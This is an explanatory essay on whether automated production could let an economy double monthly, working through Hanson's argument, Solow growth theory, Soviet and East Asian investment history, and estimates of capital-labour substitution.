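# Could an economy double every month once machines make machines? Capital, labour and the speed of growth

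## The claim that an economy could double every month

The world economy's output now doubles about every fifteen years. Economists attribute most of the long-run growth of rich countries to innovation, meaning better products and methods, rather than to more machines. A small number of economists and AI forecasters argue that a shortage of workers holds growth to this pace. In their view, if machines could do people's work and factories could build those machines, output might double in a year, a few months, or even one month.

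The monthly figure comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who argued for it in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post dates from about 2016, when Hanson published the book it refers to. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) had already described a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, then made manufactured workers central to the idea.

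### A workshop that makes lathes

A workshop that makes lathes, the machines that cut metal parts, can illustrate the few economic ideas the argument needs. It has ten lathes and ten machinists, and it makes ten new lathes a year. This example ignores the cost of steel and electricity. The new lathes are the workshop's output, the machinists' work is its labour, and the lathes on the shop floor are its capital, which means produced things that help to produce more. Each year the owner sells eight of the new lathes to cover wages and household bills and keeps two, a saving rate of 20%. One old lathe wears out each year, so depreciation is 10%. The workshop ends the year with eleven lathes.

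Suppose a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists buys an eleventh lathe. The new lathe is useful when another breaks down, but otherwise nobody is free to run it, and a twelfth would be less useful still. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital: each extra machine adds less output when the amount of labour stays the same. The owner could hire an eleventh machinist, but only by taking one from another employer, so a whole economy cannot add workers this way.

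Now suppose the workshop can build a mechanical machinist that is as good as a human one and costs as much as a lathe, and it replaces its staff with ten of them. A year's work now yields five new pairs, each a lathe with its own operator. If the owner keeps all five and one old pair wears out, the workshop goes from ten pairs to fourteen, all of them in use. It grows by 40% a year and doubles in a little over two years, as long as it has enough steel and floor space.

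But if the owner keeps selling eight-tenths of the output, the rest is only enough to make one new pair a year. That pair replaces the one that wore out, so the workshop does not grow. Mechanical machinists remove the limit that human labour put on growth, but the growth rate still depends on how much the owner saves and how long a pair takes to produce its own replacement.

### Hanson's argument

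Hanson makes the same case for the economy as a whole. In steps, it runs:

1. Factories can double physical capital in somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.
2. The number of human workers grows far more slowly.
3. Capital is of little use without workers to go with it.
4. So economies today have to grow mainly through innovation.
5. If factories could make substitutes for almost all human workers, this limit would go, and output could plausibly double every month or so.

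Economists call an economy of this last kind an AK model, one in which output simply rises in proportion to capital.

Most of this is not very controversial. A worker takes about two decades to raise and train, and societies no longer have more children as they grow richer. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argues that for most of the past 10,000 years more output led to more people, who produced more output. The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came with industrial wealth, broke that link in the late nineteenth century.

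That machines are a poor investment without workers is also unsurprising. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the most recent restatement of the case, points out how little people now invest in growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital. Binder argues that this is sensible because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. The same reasoning explains why growth at the technological frontier needs new ideas. Economists derive that result for an economy that cannot manufacture its workforce, so it does not hold for one that can.

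Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay singles out labour, rather than energy or materials, because labour goes into everything. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each account for only a few percent of a rich economy, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would do little for the whole. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of American output when Hanson wrote, so on this view radical nanotechnology would only make a small sector's equipment cheap.

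The argument also assumes less than many forecasts about AI do. It does not require machines that are more intelligent than people or that redesign themselves. Hanson contrasts it with the "intelligence explosion", the idea that clever machines will build cleverer ones in a rapid loop. He regards that as one of thousands of feedback loops somebody might imagine, and sees no special reason to believe in it. Binder, too, assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Both arguments require a great deal of machine labour, meaning robots and AI software that do the work employers now pay people to do.

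Hanson's argument requires machines to replace "almost all" human labour. In the comments below the post, someone who appears to be Hanson replies that the argument applies only after machines have displaced nearly every human worker. Another reader shows why this condition matters with the example of a factory that builds a copy of itself whenever a person pushes a button. The factories will multiply quickly for a while, but then only as fast as the number of people who push the buttons grows. In the limiting case, full automation, machines can do every task that production needs at a competitive cost.

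The argument's weak point is its first step, the claim that factories double capital in weeks to months. The speed of the conclusion depends entirely on that figure, and Hanson gives no source or calculation for it in the Overcoming Bias post. Had he written "a year" instead, the same argument would have led to yearly doubling. Writers who share the logic but calculate the figure tend to get about a year, as Binder does. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robot factories that build robot factories, also puts the first doublings at about a year with present physical technology, and reaches days or weeks only after great technical improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a looser range, from every few years down to months.

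Hanson's own earlier estimate was lower as well. In his 2008 essay, he wrote that the power to make and retire machine workers at will "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". Starting from a fifteen-year doubling time, that means doubling every four to seven and a half years, which would be extraordinary but much slower than every month. He reached shorter times by adding two further effects. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so a workforce of computers keeps getting cheaper, and computers improve faster as more people use and study them. The later post leaves out both effects and relies on the factories, along with a pattern in the size of the jumps between the growth rates of foraging, farming and industry. That pattern is a reason to take monthly doubling seriously if one trusts it, but it doesn't measure what factories can do.

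### The arithmetic of doubling

If output grows at a continuous rate g per year, then after t years it has multiplied by e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. It doubles when e^(gt) = 2, so

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

At 2% a year, a normal pace for a rich country, output doubles in 0.69/0.02, or about 35 years. For output to double in one month, a twelfth of a year, g must be 0.69 × 12, or about 8.3 per year.

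| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate (per year) | Output after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 15 years (the world economy now) | 0.046 | 1.05 |
| 2.6 years | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 |

The middle row is the threshold for what Davidson calls "explosive growth", a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year. Monthly doubling is so much faster that percentages become confusing. Output would rise by 409,500% in a year, but because growth compounds, the equivalent continuous rate is only 8.3 per year, which could be misread as growth of 830%. At its present speed, the world economy would take 180 years to double twelve times.

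No economy can keep doubling every month for long. After two years, it would be nearly 17 million times its starting size. Hanson expects monthly doubling to last only a year or so before something else changes. Even so short a burst could leave an economy thousands of times larger.

Monthly doubling would also require machines to reproduce much faster than the lathes in the workshop, where a pair takes two years to produce another pair. If every new pair went to work as soon as it was finished and none of the output was consumed, a pair would have to produce its own replacement in about 44 days for the stock to double every month. The figure is longer than a month because new pairs start adding to output before the month ends. If the owner used only half the output for expansion, the time allowed would drop to 22 days.

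Saving also matters when growth is slower, though less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of automated factories that could double in number every two years if they did nothing but copy themselves. If a quarter of them made other goods instead, the stock would grow 1.75-fold in two years and take about two and a half years to double.

The word "economy" is still ambiguous. It may mean gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up final goods and services at their market prices, or physical output, the quantities of steel, electricity, machines and houses produced. The two could diverge widely if machines made machines, because the goods that multiplied fastest would also become very cheap. For that reason, Binder forecasts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

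### Permitted, achievable, likely

Whether an economy could double every month is three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The evidence on whether economic theory permits monthly doubling is mathematical. Growth models show what follows if machines can or cannot replace workers, if some inputs stay scarce, or if people save more or less. The history of countries that invested very heavily is also relevant, because it tests whether extra machines stop being worth the investment when the workforce doesn't grow. But a model in which output doubles monthly shows only that its assumptions imply monthly doubling, and assuming a high enough productivity of capital can produce any growth rate.

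Whether known production methods could double an economy every month is a matter of measurement. Economists can use input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a set of industries could expand if they reinvested everything. Engineers' figures for the cost of a robot, or the time it takes to build a factory or a power station, provide a separate check. Hanson's "weeks to months" is a claim of this kind, although the rest of the argument is based on theory.

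The evidence is much weaker on whether such growth is likely and, if so, when it would happen. Somebody has to invent the machine labour, owners have to choose to invest rather than consume, and governments have to let them. Simulations of the transition help assess the second condition. For the others, the evidence comes from past accelerations in growth, surveys of experts, and bets. Binder's calculation assumes AI that can do human cognitive work, and Binder says that no one knows whether such AI will come in 2030 or 2050. A note accompanying a forum copy of the podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), correctly says that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

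Sceptics often start from this last question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* notes that an economy at the technological frontier finds it very hard to sustain even about 3% growth a year, and argues that this should make us doubt much higher rates. That is a fair reason to think such rates unlikely, but it doesn't answer the theory, because 3% is hard to sustain in an economy that can't manufacture workers, and the theory is about one that can.

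Faster growth could also surprise people who watch for early signs. In a companion post on Overcoming Bias, *Lognormal Jobs*, Hanson supposes that the computing power needed to replace a worker varies enormously from job to job, with its logarithm following a bell curve. Computers that improve exponentially would then take over jobs at a roughly steady rate, with some bursts and lulls, which Hanson thinks is about what has happened so far. If machines must replace almost all workers before growth speeds up greatly, automation might proceed for decades without much change in the growth rate, until machines began to take over the last few kinds of job that production needs.

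## Theory: why adding machines to a fixed workforce stops paying

A workshop with ten machinists gains little from an eleventh lathe. The standard model of economic growth applies the same reasoning to a whole economy and shows what happens if the economy keeps adding machines. Robert Solow of MIT published the model in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* in February 1956. Trevor Swan of the Australian National University developed it independently and published ten months later, so economists call it the Solow-Swan model or, more often, the Solow model.

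Solow wanted to improve on an older theory, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which each unit of output required a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that, under this theory, a country with workers to spare could seemingly double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. This had sounded implausible to him, and although he no longer remembered exactly why, he had found a reason in his own model.

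### Saving, wear and the steady state

The model economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. Y stands for output per year, K for capital and L for the number of workers. E stands for technology that makes workers more productive, so that EL is the workforce adjusted for its productivity. In the form that economists use most, called Cobb-Douglas,

Y = K^a (EL)^(1−a)

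The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. If competition ensures that each machine earns its owner what it adds to output, a equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (Mankiw, Romer and Weil, 1990) puts that share at roughly a third. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but with a = 1/3, doubling machines alone raises it by about 26%, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

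Capital grows by whatever people save, less whatever wears out:

change in K per year = sY − δK

Here s is the saving rate and δ the depreciation rate. (Solow defined output as what remains after replacing worn-out machines, so his own equation has no depreciation term.)

Depreciation rises in proportion to the number of machines. Saving rises in proportion to output, which grows more slowly than the number of machines because of diminishing returns. An economy with few machines per worker therefore saves more than it needs for replacements, and its stock of machines grows. As the stock grows, the surplus shrinks until all saving goes into replacing what wears out. Economists call this the steady state. It is stable because an economy with more machines than this would save too little to replace them all, and its stock would shrink.

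If the workforce grows, some saving has to go toward machines for the new workers, so machines per worker settle at a lower level than with a fixed workforce. Total output then grows as fast as the workforce, but output per worker stays constant.

### Doubling the saving rate

Take an economy with a constant workforce and no technical progress, so that E can stay at 1. Let a be 1/3, the saving rate 20% and depreciation 5%. If k is capital per worker, output per worker is k^(1/3), and the steady state is the value of k at which saving equals wear:

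0.20 × k^(1/3) = 0.05 × k

k^(2/3) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

k = 4^(3/2) = 8

Each worker has 8 units of capital and produces 8^(1/3) = 2 units of output a year. Of this, 0.4 goes into new machines, just enough to replace the 5% of capital that wears out each year, and the worker's household consumes the other 1.6.

Suppose everyone saves 40% instead. The same steps give k^(2/3) = 8, so capital per worker rises to about 22.6 and output per worker to about 2.83. The economy ends up with nearly three times as many machines but only 41% more output. In general, steady-state output per worker is proportional to s^(a/(1−a)). When a is one third, this is the square root of the saving rate, so doubling the saving rate multiplies output per worker by the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

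| Years after saving doubles | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Growth of output (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 11.6 | 2.27 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 14.5 | 2.44 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 19.5 | 2.69 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 22.0 | 2.80 | 0.03% |
| Eventually | 22.6 | 2.83 | 0 |

Growth peaks on the day saving doubles, at less than 2% a year. If every machine had kept yielding a quarter of a unit of output, as in the old recipe, capital and output would both have grown by 5% a year forever.

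The people who save more gain little, and only after a long wait. Their consumption drops at once from 1.6 to 1.2, takes about 45 years to return to 1.6, and levels off at about 1.7. They gain so little because each added machine yields less than the one before. At the original saving rate, an extra unit of capital adds 8.3% of its own value to output each year, or 3.3% after wear. At the higher saving rate it adds 4.2%, which is less than the 5% that wears out. Investors who cared about returns would have stopped adding capital long before that point. Solow considered a version in which people save less as the return on capital falls, and found that if saving eventually stops, capital per worker cannot rise without limit. Binder observes that Americans put little into new capital beyond replacement, as one would expect when returns fall this way.

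Even with a saving rate of 100%, so that nothing was consumed, output per worker in the example would approach only 4.47, a little over twice its starting level. It would take about 42 years to double and would not double again.

Fast factories alone do not remove the limit, even if they can double capital in weeks, as Hanson claims. Suppose an invention let the same machines and workers produce ten times as much of everything. At a saving rate of 20%, output would jump tenfold, and the extra saving would pay for more machines until output was about 32 times its original level. Growth would be very fast for a while, but with the same number of workers, diminishing returns would bring it back to zero.

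The gain from saving depends on the value of a, and one third may be too low. When Mankiw and colleagues compared the model with data from 1960 to 1985, countries that saved more were richer, but by more than the model predicted with a at one third. In a sample of 75 countries, the data implied a value of 0.59. They could explain the difference by treating education as a second kind of capital, since a country that grows richer by saving also builds up more schooling. In that version, doubling investment in machines doubles output per worker instead of raising it by 41%. At the rates they assumed, the economy also takes about 35 years to get halfway to its new level, compared with about 17 in the simpler model. Even with this larger effect, more saving raises the level of output but does not produce permanent growth.

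### Where lasting growth comes from

A single invention raises output once, so lasting growth requires continued invention. Suppose E rises by 2% a year. Technology that makes labour more productive has improved at about that rate in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023).

In the production function, a 2% rise in E has the same effect as hiring 2% more workers. The economy can therefore add 2% more machines each year without running into diminishing returns. Capital, output and EL all grow at 2%, and because the number of people has not changed, output per person grows at 2% as well. For capital to keep pace, saving must cover both wear and expansion:

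sY = (δ + g)K, so K/Y = s / (δ + g)

where g is the growth rate of E. With 20% saving and 5% depreciation, capital settles at 0.20/0.07, or about 2.9 times annual output. If people save 40%, it settles at 5.7 times annual output, and output ends up 41% higher than it would otherwise have been. In both cases the growth rate is 2%. The saving rate affects how rich the economy is, but has no effect on how fast it grows in the long run.

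*Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2008) says that Swan analysed technical progress more fully than Solow did, and that his diagram shows directly that the ratio of output to capital settles at a steady level. An error in Solow's algebra kept his 1956 paper from showing the same result.

In this model's economy, all growth in output per worker depends on innovation, even though the usual statistics credit machines with a third of it. Growth accounting, the standard method for dividing growth among its sources, credits capital with its own growth rate multiplied by a. Here that is a third of 2%, or 0.67 percentage points a year. The other 1.33 points count as growth in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of capital and labour. But the growth in capital itself depends on better technology, which raises output. People save part of the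 increase, and their saving pays for the machines that growth accounting treats as a separate source. If E stopped rising, capital per worker would soon stop rising too, and machines would no longer contribute to growth.

Historically, adding capital accounted for only a small share of American growth. Solow found that output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that more capital per hour accounted for one-eighth of the increase, less than he had expected. He attributed the other seven-eighths to "technical change in the broadest sense", a residual that includes better education and the movement of workers off farms as well as inventions. Edward Denison's more detailed accounts gave a similar figure for capital, 12% of the growth in American business output between 1929 and 1982. Denison attributed 34% of growth to new knowledge alone.

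Investment may still do more than these accounts suggest, because firms often have to buy new equipment before they can use a new technology. Solow had built this into a model by 1958, but Denison concluded that it explained nothing extra. Edward Wolff later compared seven rich countries over a century and found that those that invested fastest also had the fastest technical progress. Solow liked this result, but admitted that rapid progress might have caused the investment by making it profitable. Even if investment was the cause, more of it would only speed up the adoption of existing technologies, and the long-run growth rate would stay the same.

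### Ideas and the people who find them

Technology can go on raising output per worker because any number of people can use an idea at once. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, Jones (2019) compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the program, once written, can help every worker who has a computer, however many there are. A company that wants to double its output needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can use the same blueprints. Since doubling the factories and workers is enough to double output, doubling the stock of useful ideas as well more than doubles it.

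But researchers have to find the ideas, and this has become harder. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) reports a typical estimate that the growth from a given amount of research halves every 12 years. The density of computer chips, for example, doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Steady progress has thus required a growing number of researchers. In Jones's model, long-run growth in income per person is proportional to growth in the population that supplies them.

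The United States has grown faster than that since 1950. Jones attributes only about a fifth of its growth to rising population, and the rest to more education, better use of talent and a larger share of people in research, none of which can rise for ever. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year. A shortage of people therefore limits growth in research as well as in production.

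### What the result assumes

Solow's conclusion depends on the assumption that workers cannot be manufactured. In 1953, he and Paul Samuelson had proved a theorem about economies in which every commodity helps to produce every other. In a footnote to his 1956 paper, Solow explains why the theorem does not apply to his model: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." He takes the size of the workforce as given by demography.

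Labour is an unusual input because people, like bacteria, make more of themselves. As Jones points out, this means that populations naturally grow in proportion to their size. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes while the nutrients last. In Solow's model, the stock of machines cannot keep growing in proportion to its size without more people to run them.

The conclusion also requires that machines be imperfect replacements for people. In the Cobb-Douglas form, an economy with no workers produces nothing, however many machines it owns. Solow's founding paper also tried a form in which machines can produce something without workers, and found that output per worker grows without limit if saving is high enough. This exception does not seem to describe present economies. Trammell and Korinek take the evidence to show that capital replaces labour no more easily than in the Cobb-Douglas case,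 and possibly less easily.

Solow's model omits land. Swan included it as a fixed input, so in his model technology must keep improving just to prevent a growing population from becoming poorer.

In Swan's model, more saving again gave only a temporary boost to growth, and he looked for ways it might do more. According to Solow, whom Dimand and Spencer quote, Swan found that if higher output per head made the labour force grow faster, the economy would have something like the "unlimited supply of labor" that the development economist Arthur Lewis had described, and investment would have a much larger effect. Swan was thinking of human workers, whereas in Hanson's argument the unlimited supply would come from factories.

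## The historical record of growth driven by investment

The history of the Soviet Union provides one of the most thorough tests of Solow's model. In 1928 the country had a nearly unlimited supply of labour, because its farms employed far more people than they needed and the government could move them into factories about as fast as it built the factories. It invested heavily over the next six decades, at first with surplus workers and later without them.

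According to Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001), Soviet planners raised investment from 8% of output in 1928 to more than 20% by the mid-1930s. They also raised the share of machinery and construction that went back into making more machinery from 7% to 23%. In Allen's simulations, capital outside farming grows about 2.5-fold between 1928 and 1939 with the higher share, which matches what happened, and only 1.5-fold with the lower one.

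These were machines making machines, with plenty of people to run them, and output grew by almost 6% a year. That was among the best performances in the world at the time, but far from explosive. As in the lathe workshop, the pace depended on saving and on how much each machine produced. Allen puts Soviet capital in 1928 at about twice a year's output, so investing 20% of output added 10% to the capital stock each year, or 7% after wear.

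### When the Soviet Union ran out of workers

Growth accounting can show how much of the later growth came from extra machines and workers. In the 1960s, Soviet capital grew by 8.0% a year and labour by 1.7%. Weighted by income shares of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, they account for 2.7 + 1.1 = 3.8 percentage points of annual growth. Output grew by 5.2% a year, which leaves 1.4 points for total factor productivity. The table gives figures that Gur Ofer compiled in 1987 and Allen reproduces. Ofer's weights differ slightly from those used here, and the productivity column also allows for land.

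| Period | Output (% per year) | Capital | Labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

By the early 1980s capital was growing three times as fast as output, and there were too few people to operate it. Unfilled vacancies on the first shift rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. A research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported in the 1970s that 10 to 12% of new capital stood idle because of the labour shortage.

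Taken literally, the negative numbers in the last column mean that the country got less output from the same machines and workers each year. Soviet industry may have become less efficient, but the weights may also be wrong. The calculation gives capital a weight of about a third however plentiful it becomes, as in a Cobb-Douglas economy. If machines replace workers less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, capital's weight should shrink as machines accumulate, and the apparent fall in productivity would be diminishing returns to capital.

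The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. It is the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, it is 1. If it is 0, machines and workers are useful only in fixed proportions, so a lathe without a machinist adds nothing to output.

Martin Weitzman estimated in 1970 that the Soviet elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.4. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, estimated it again with data for 1950 to 1987, using a production function with a constant elasticity and allowing the rate of technical progress to differ from decade to decade. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reviews and replicates their work and reports that their estimate from CIA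 data was 0.37. With an elasticity this low, estimated productivity growth is steady at about 1.1% a year, and the falling yield of new capital explains the whole slowdown. Japan and South Korea had relied just as much on adding capital, but Easterly and Fischer argue that diminishing returns hurt them less because their machines could replace workers more easily.

That estimate is fragile. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found that the equation wrongly let the level of technology jump between decades, when only its growth rate should have changed. According to Saul, correcting this doubles the elasticity to 0.75, with much larger margins of error. Productivity growth then falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, reports that Beare himself thinks the data are too poor to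 establish almost anything about the elasticity. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity in a revised model. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, used a different method and found both an elasticity of about 0.25 and declining productivity growth, and thinks it reasonable to blame both for the Soviet slowdown.

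Allen considers the low elasticity an illusion, although he accepts that it fits the facts. When he put Weitzman's production function into a Solow model, the result was within 10% of actual Soviet output per head in 1989. But Japan had a similar history of investment and grew much faster. Between 1950 and 1989 the Soviet Union raised investment from 22% to 35% of output, and Japan from 17% to 38%. Output per head rose from $2,834 to $7,078 in the Soviet Union and from $1,873 to $17,757 in Japan, in 1991 dollars. By 1989 Japan had almost twice as much capital per head, so diminishing returns should have slowed its growth more.

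In Allen's account, Soviet planners wasted the money. Japan built nine large steelworks on new coastal sites. The Soviet Union had also built efficient new plants in the 1960s, but then turned to refitting old ones, where extra capacity cost 55% more. From 1975 to 1985, capital in the iron and steel industry grew by 55%, while output grew by 10% and employment by 9%. As the older mines ran down, planners also invested heavily in Siberia. Capital in coal mining grew by 62% in the same decade and output by 4%. The arms race also drew engineers away from civilian research. An economist who fits a production function to such figures sees capital growing much faster than output, and concludes that machines cannot replace workers.

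The evidence of waste in particular industries is persuasive, and it makes the Soviet Union a less reliable measure of diminishing returns. The idle machines are more direct evidence for Hanson's claim that capital is of little use without workers, and this evidence does not depend on an estimate of the elasticity. Allen also agrees that growth became harder once the surplus farm labour was gone, but he blames the planners for responding badly.

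### East Asia and the speed record

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan raised output per head by 6 to 7% a year for about twenty-five years, doubling it every ten to twelve years. Many observers took this as proof of unusual skill in adopting new technology. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) used growth accounting to test this view.

*The Tyranny of Numbers* reports that in all four economies a larger share of people had taken jobs and workers had more schooling. Except in Hong Kong, the share of output going to investment had also risen rapidly, in some cases to three or four times its former level, and employment in manufacturing and other non-farm sectors had grown one and a half to two times as fast as the working population as a whole. After carefully adjusting the inputs for these changes, Young found that growth in total factor productivity was within the range that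 rich countries and Latin America had achieved over equally long periods. In an earlier comparison of the two city economies, Young had found that productivity contributed substantially to growth in Hong Kong and hardly at all in Singapore.

Paul Krugman brought these results to a wide audience in 1994 and compared Singapore's growth with that of the Soviet Union. The Irish Times' *Fading smiles on the faces of the tigers* sets out the reasoning. A country can greatly increase the share of its people who work, their schooling and its investment rate, but it cannot keep increasing them, so Singapore was unlikely to repeat its past growth. The acknowledgements in *The Tyranny of Numbers* record that Singapore's government, which had supplied some of the data, disagreed with all of Young's conclusions.

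Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, tested the results with prices instead of quantities. All output becomes somebody's income, so Y = wL + rK, where w is the wage and r is what a unit of capital earns. Output growth therefore equals the growth of w and L, weighted by labour's share of income, plus the growth of r and K, weighted by capital's share. Subtracting the weighted growth of L and K from both sides leaves total factor productivity growth, as Young measured it, on the left and the weighted growth of w and r on the right. With perfect data the two calculations would agree.

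Hsieh's estimates of productivity growth match the conventional ones for South Korea and Hong Kong, but are higher by 1 point a year for Taiwan and by more than 2 for Singapore. If Singapore had accumulated capital without becoming more productive, the return to capital should have fallen, but it stayed constant. Either Singapore's national accounts exaggerate how much capital it added, or better methods offset the diminishing returns. In both cases, investment explains less of Singapore's growth than Young thought. Hsieh's result is still not evidence that an economy can grow by adding machines alone, because the productivity gains would have offset diminishing returns, as innovation does in Solow's model.

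These four economies were small. Among large ones, Japan's output per head grew by about 5.8% a year over the thirty-nine years that Allen compares. China has grown faster. Its total output rose by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, according to official figures, doubling roughly every seven years. *The Visible Hand* (Wen and Fortier, 2016) describes this as an industrial revolution within a single generation. No other large economy has grown so fast for so long. Doubling every month would require a continuous growth rate nearly ninety times as high.

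China's growth has slowed even though it still invests about two fifths of its output. Official figures put growth at about 10% in 2010 and 5% in 2024. Dividing the investment share by the growth rate gives a rough measure of investment per extra unit of annual output. This ratio was between four and five in 2010 and about eight in 2024. Diminishing returns would raise the ratio, but other factors could also have raised it. A country with more capital has to spend more on replacing it, China's working-age population has stopped growing, and productivity growth may have slowed for other reasons.

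### Rich countries that invested more

In an AK economy, output is a constant A times capital, so the growth rate equals A times the share of output invested, minus the depreciation rate. A permanent rise in that share should therefore raise growth permanently. Jones (1995) tested this on fifteen rich countries from 1950 to 1988 in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The table gives his figures for the investment share in five of them.

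| Country | All investment, 1950–54 | All investment, 1985–88 | Machinery and vehicles, 1950–54 | Machinery and vehicles, 1985–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18.4% | 23.7% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Germany | 26.1% | 23.6% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Japan | 16.1% | 29.6% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| United Kingdom | 12.1% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| United States | 16.5% | 18.1% | 4.4% | 7.2% |

If each unit of capital yielded a third of a unit of output a year, the 13.5 percentage point rise in Japan's investment share should have raised its growth by 4.5 points, but its growth fell. None of the fifteen countries showed a significant upward trend in growth after 1950, and Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan showed significant declines. American growth has been steady for much longer. A trend line drawn through output per head from 1880 to 1929 predicts the 1987 level to within about 5%.

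Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Japan and much of Europe were rebuilding after the war, which made their growth in the 1950s unusually high, as Jones acknowledges. The United States was not rebuilding, but its total investment share rose by only 1.6 points. By the same arithmetic, that rise would add about half a point to its growth, too little to detect in such variable data.

Jones therefore also estimated what happens when a country's investment share rises by one percentage point and stays there. Growth picks up at once, but the effect disappears within eight years, and output per head ends up only about 1% higher. Solow's model implies a gain of about 2% if capital earns a third of income and the country starts by investing a quarter of its output. It also implies a much slower adjustment. At the rates Mankiw and colleagues assumed, only half of the gain arrives in the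 first 17 years. The estimates do not fit Solow's model closely, but they are even further from an AK economy, in which the effect on growth would never fade.

*A Defense of AK Growth Models* answers Jones with a longer run of data. Since the nineteenth century, investment rates and growth rates have moved together, except for short periods. Countries that invested more after the war also grew faster on average. These correlations do not show which came first, since firms have more reason to invest when their country is growing fast for some other reason. Hartwig (2009) examined the order of events in twenty rich countries by testing whether past changes in one series help to predict the other. The results favoured Solow's model for machines and buildings, but for education they favoured models in which accumulation can sustain growth.

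### How easily machines have replaced people

Most estimates for other economies also put the elasticity of substitution below 1, so the Soviet Union was less unusual than the comparison with Japan suggests. A survey by Chirinko (2008) found that estimates vary widely, but the weight of the evidence favours 0.4 to 0.6. Chirinko later estimated the elasticity at 0.40, after filtering out short-term fluctuations that bias the figure downward.

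Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual plants to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing. When wages rise, a plant can buy more machines for each worker. Plants that already use many machines also gain a cost advantage and take customers from the others, which makes the whole sector more flexible than a typical plant. The combined elasticity is between 0.5 and 0.7. Their 2014 draft gave higher figures for poorer countries, 0.84 for Chile and Colombia and 1.11 for India, because plants there differ more in how much machinery they use.

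Some well-known estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are above 1, including those of Thomas Piketty and of Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. But imprecise studies tended to report larger elasticities, which suggests that researchers publish high estimates more readily than low ones. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the methods they judged best reduced it to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the likely range. Gechert and colleagues admit that which methods are best is partly a matter of opinion.

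The difference between 1 and 0.5 is large for an economy that tries to grow by adding machines. Suppose capital starts with a third of income, and measure machines, workers and output so that each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the production function is

Y = 1 / ( (1/3)/K + (2/3)/L )

As K grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at two thirds as long as L is 1, so output can never exceed 1.5. The table compares this result with those for other elasticities, with the workforce and technology held constant.

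| Number of machines, starting from 1 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
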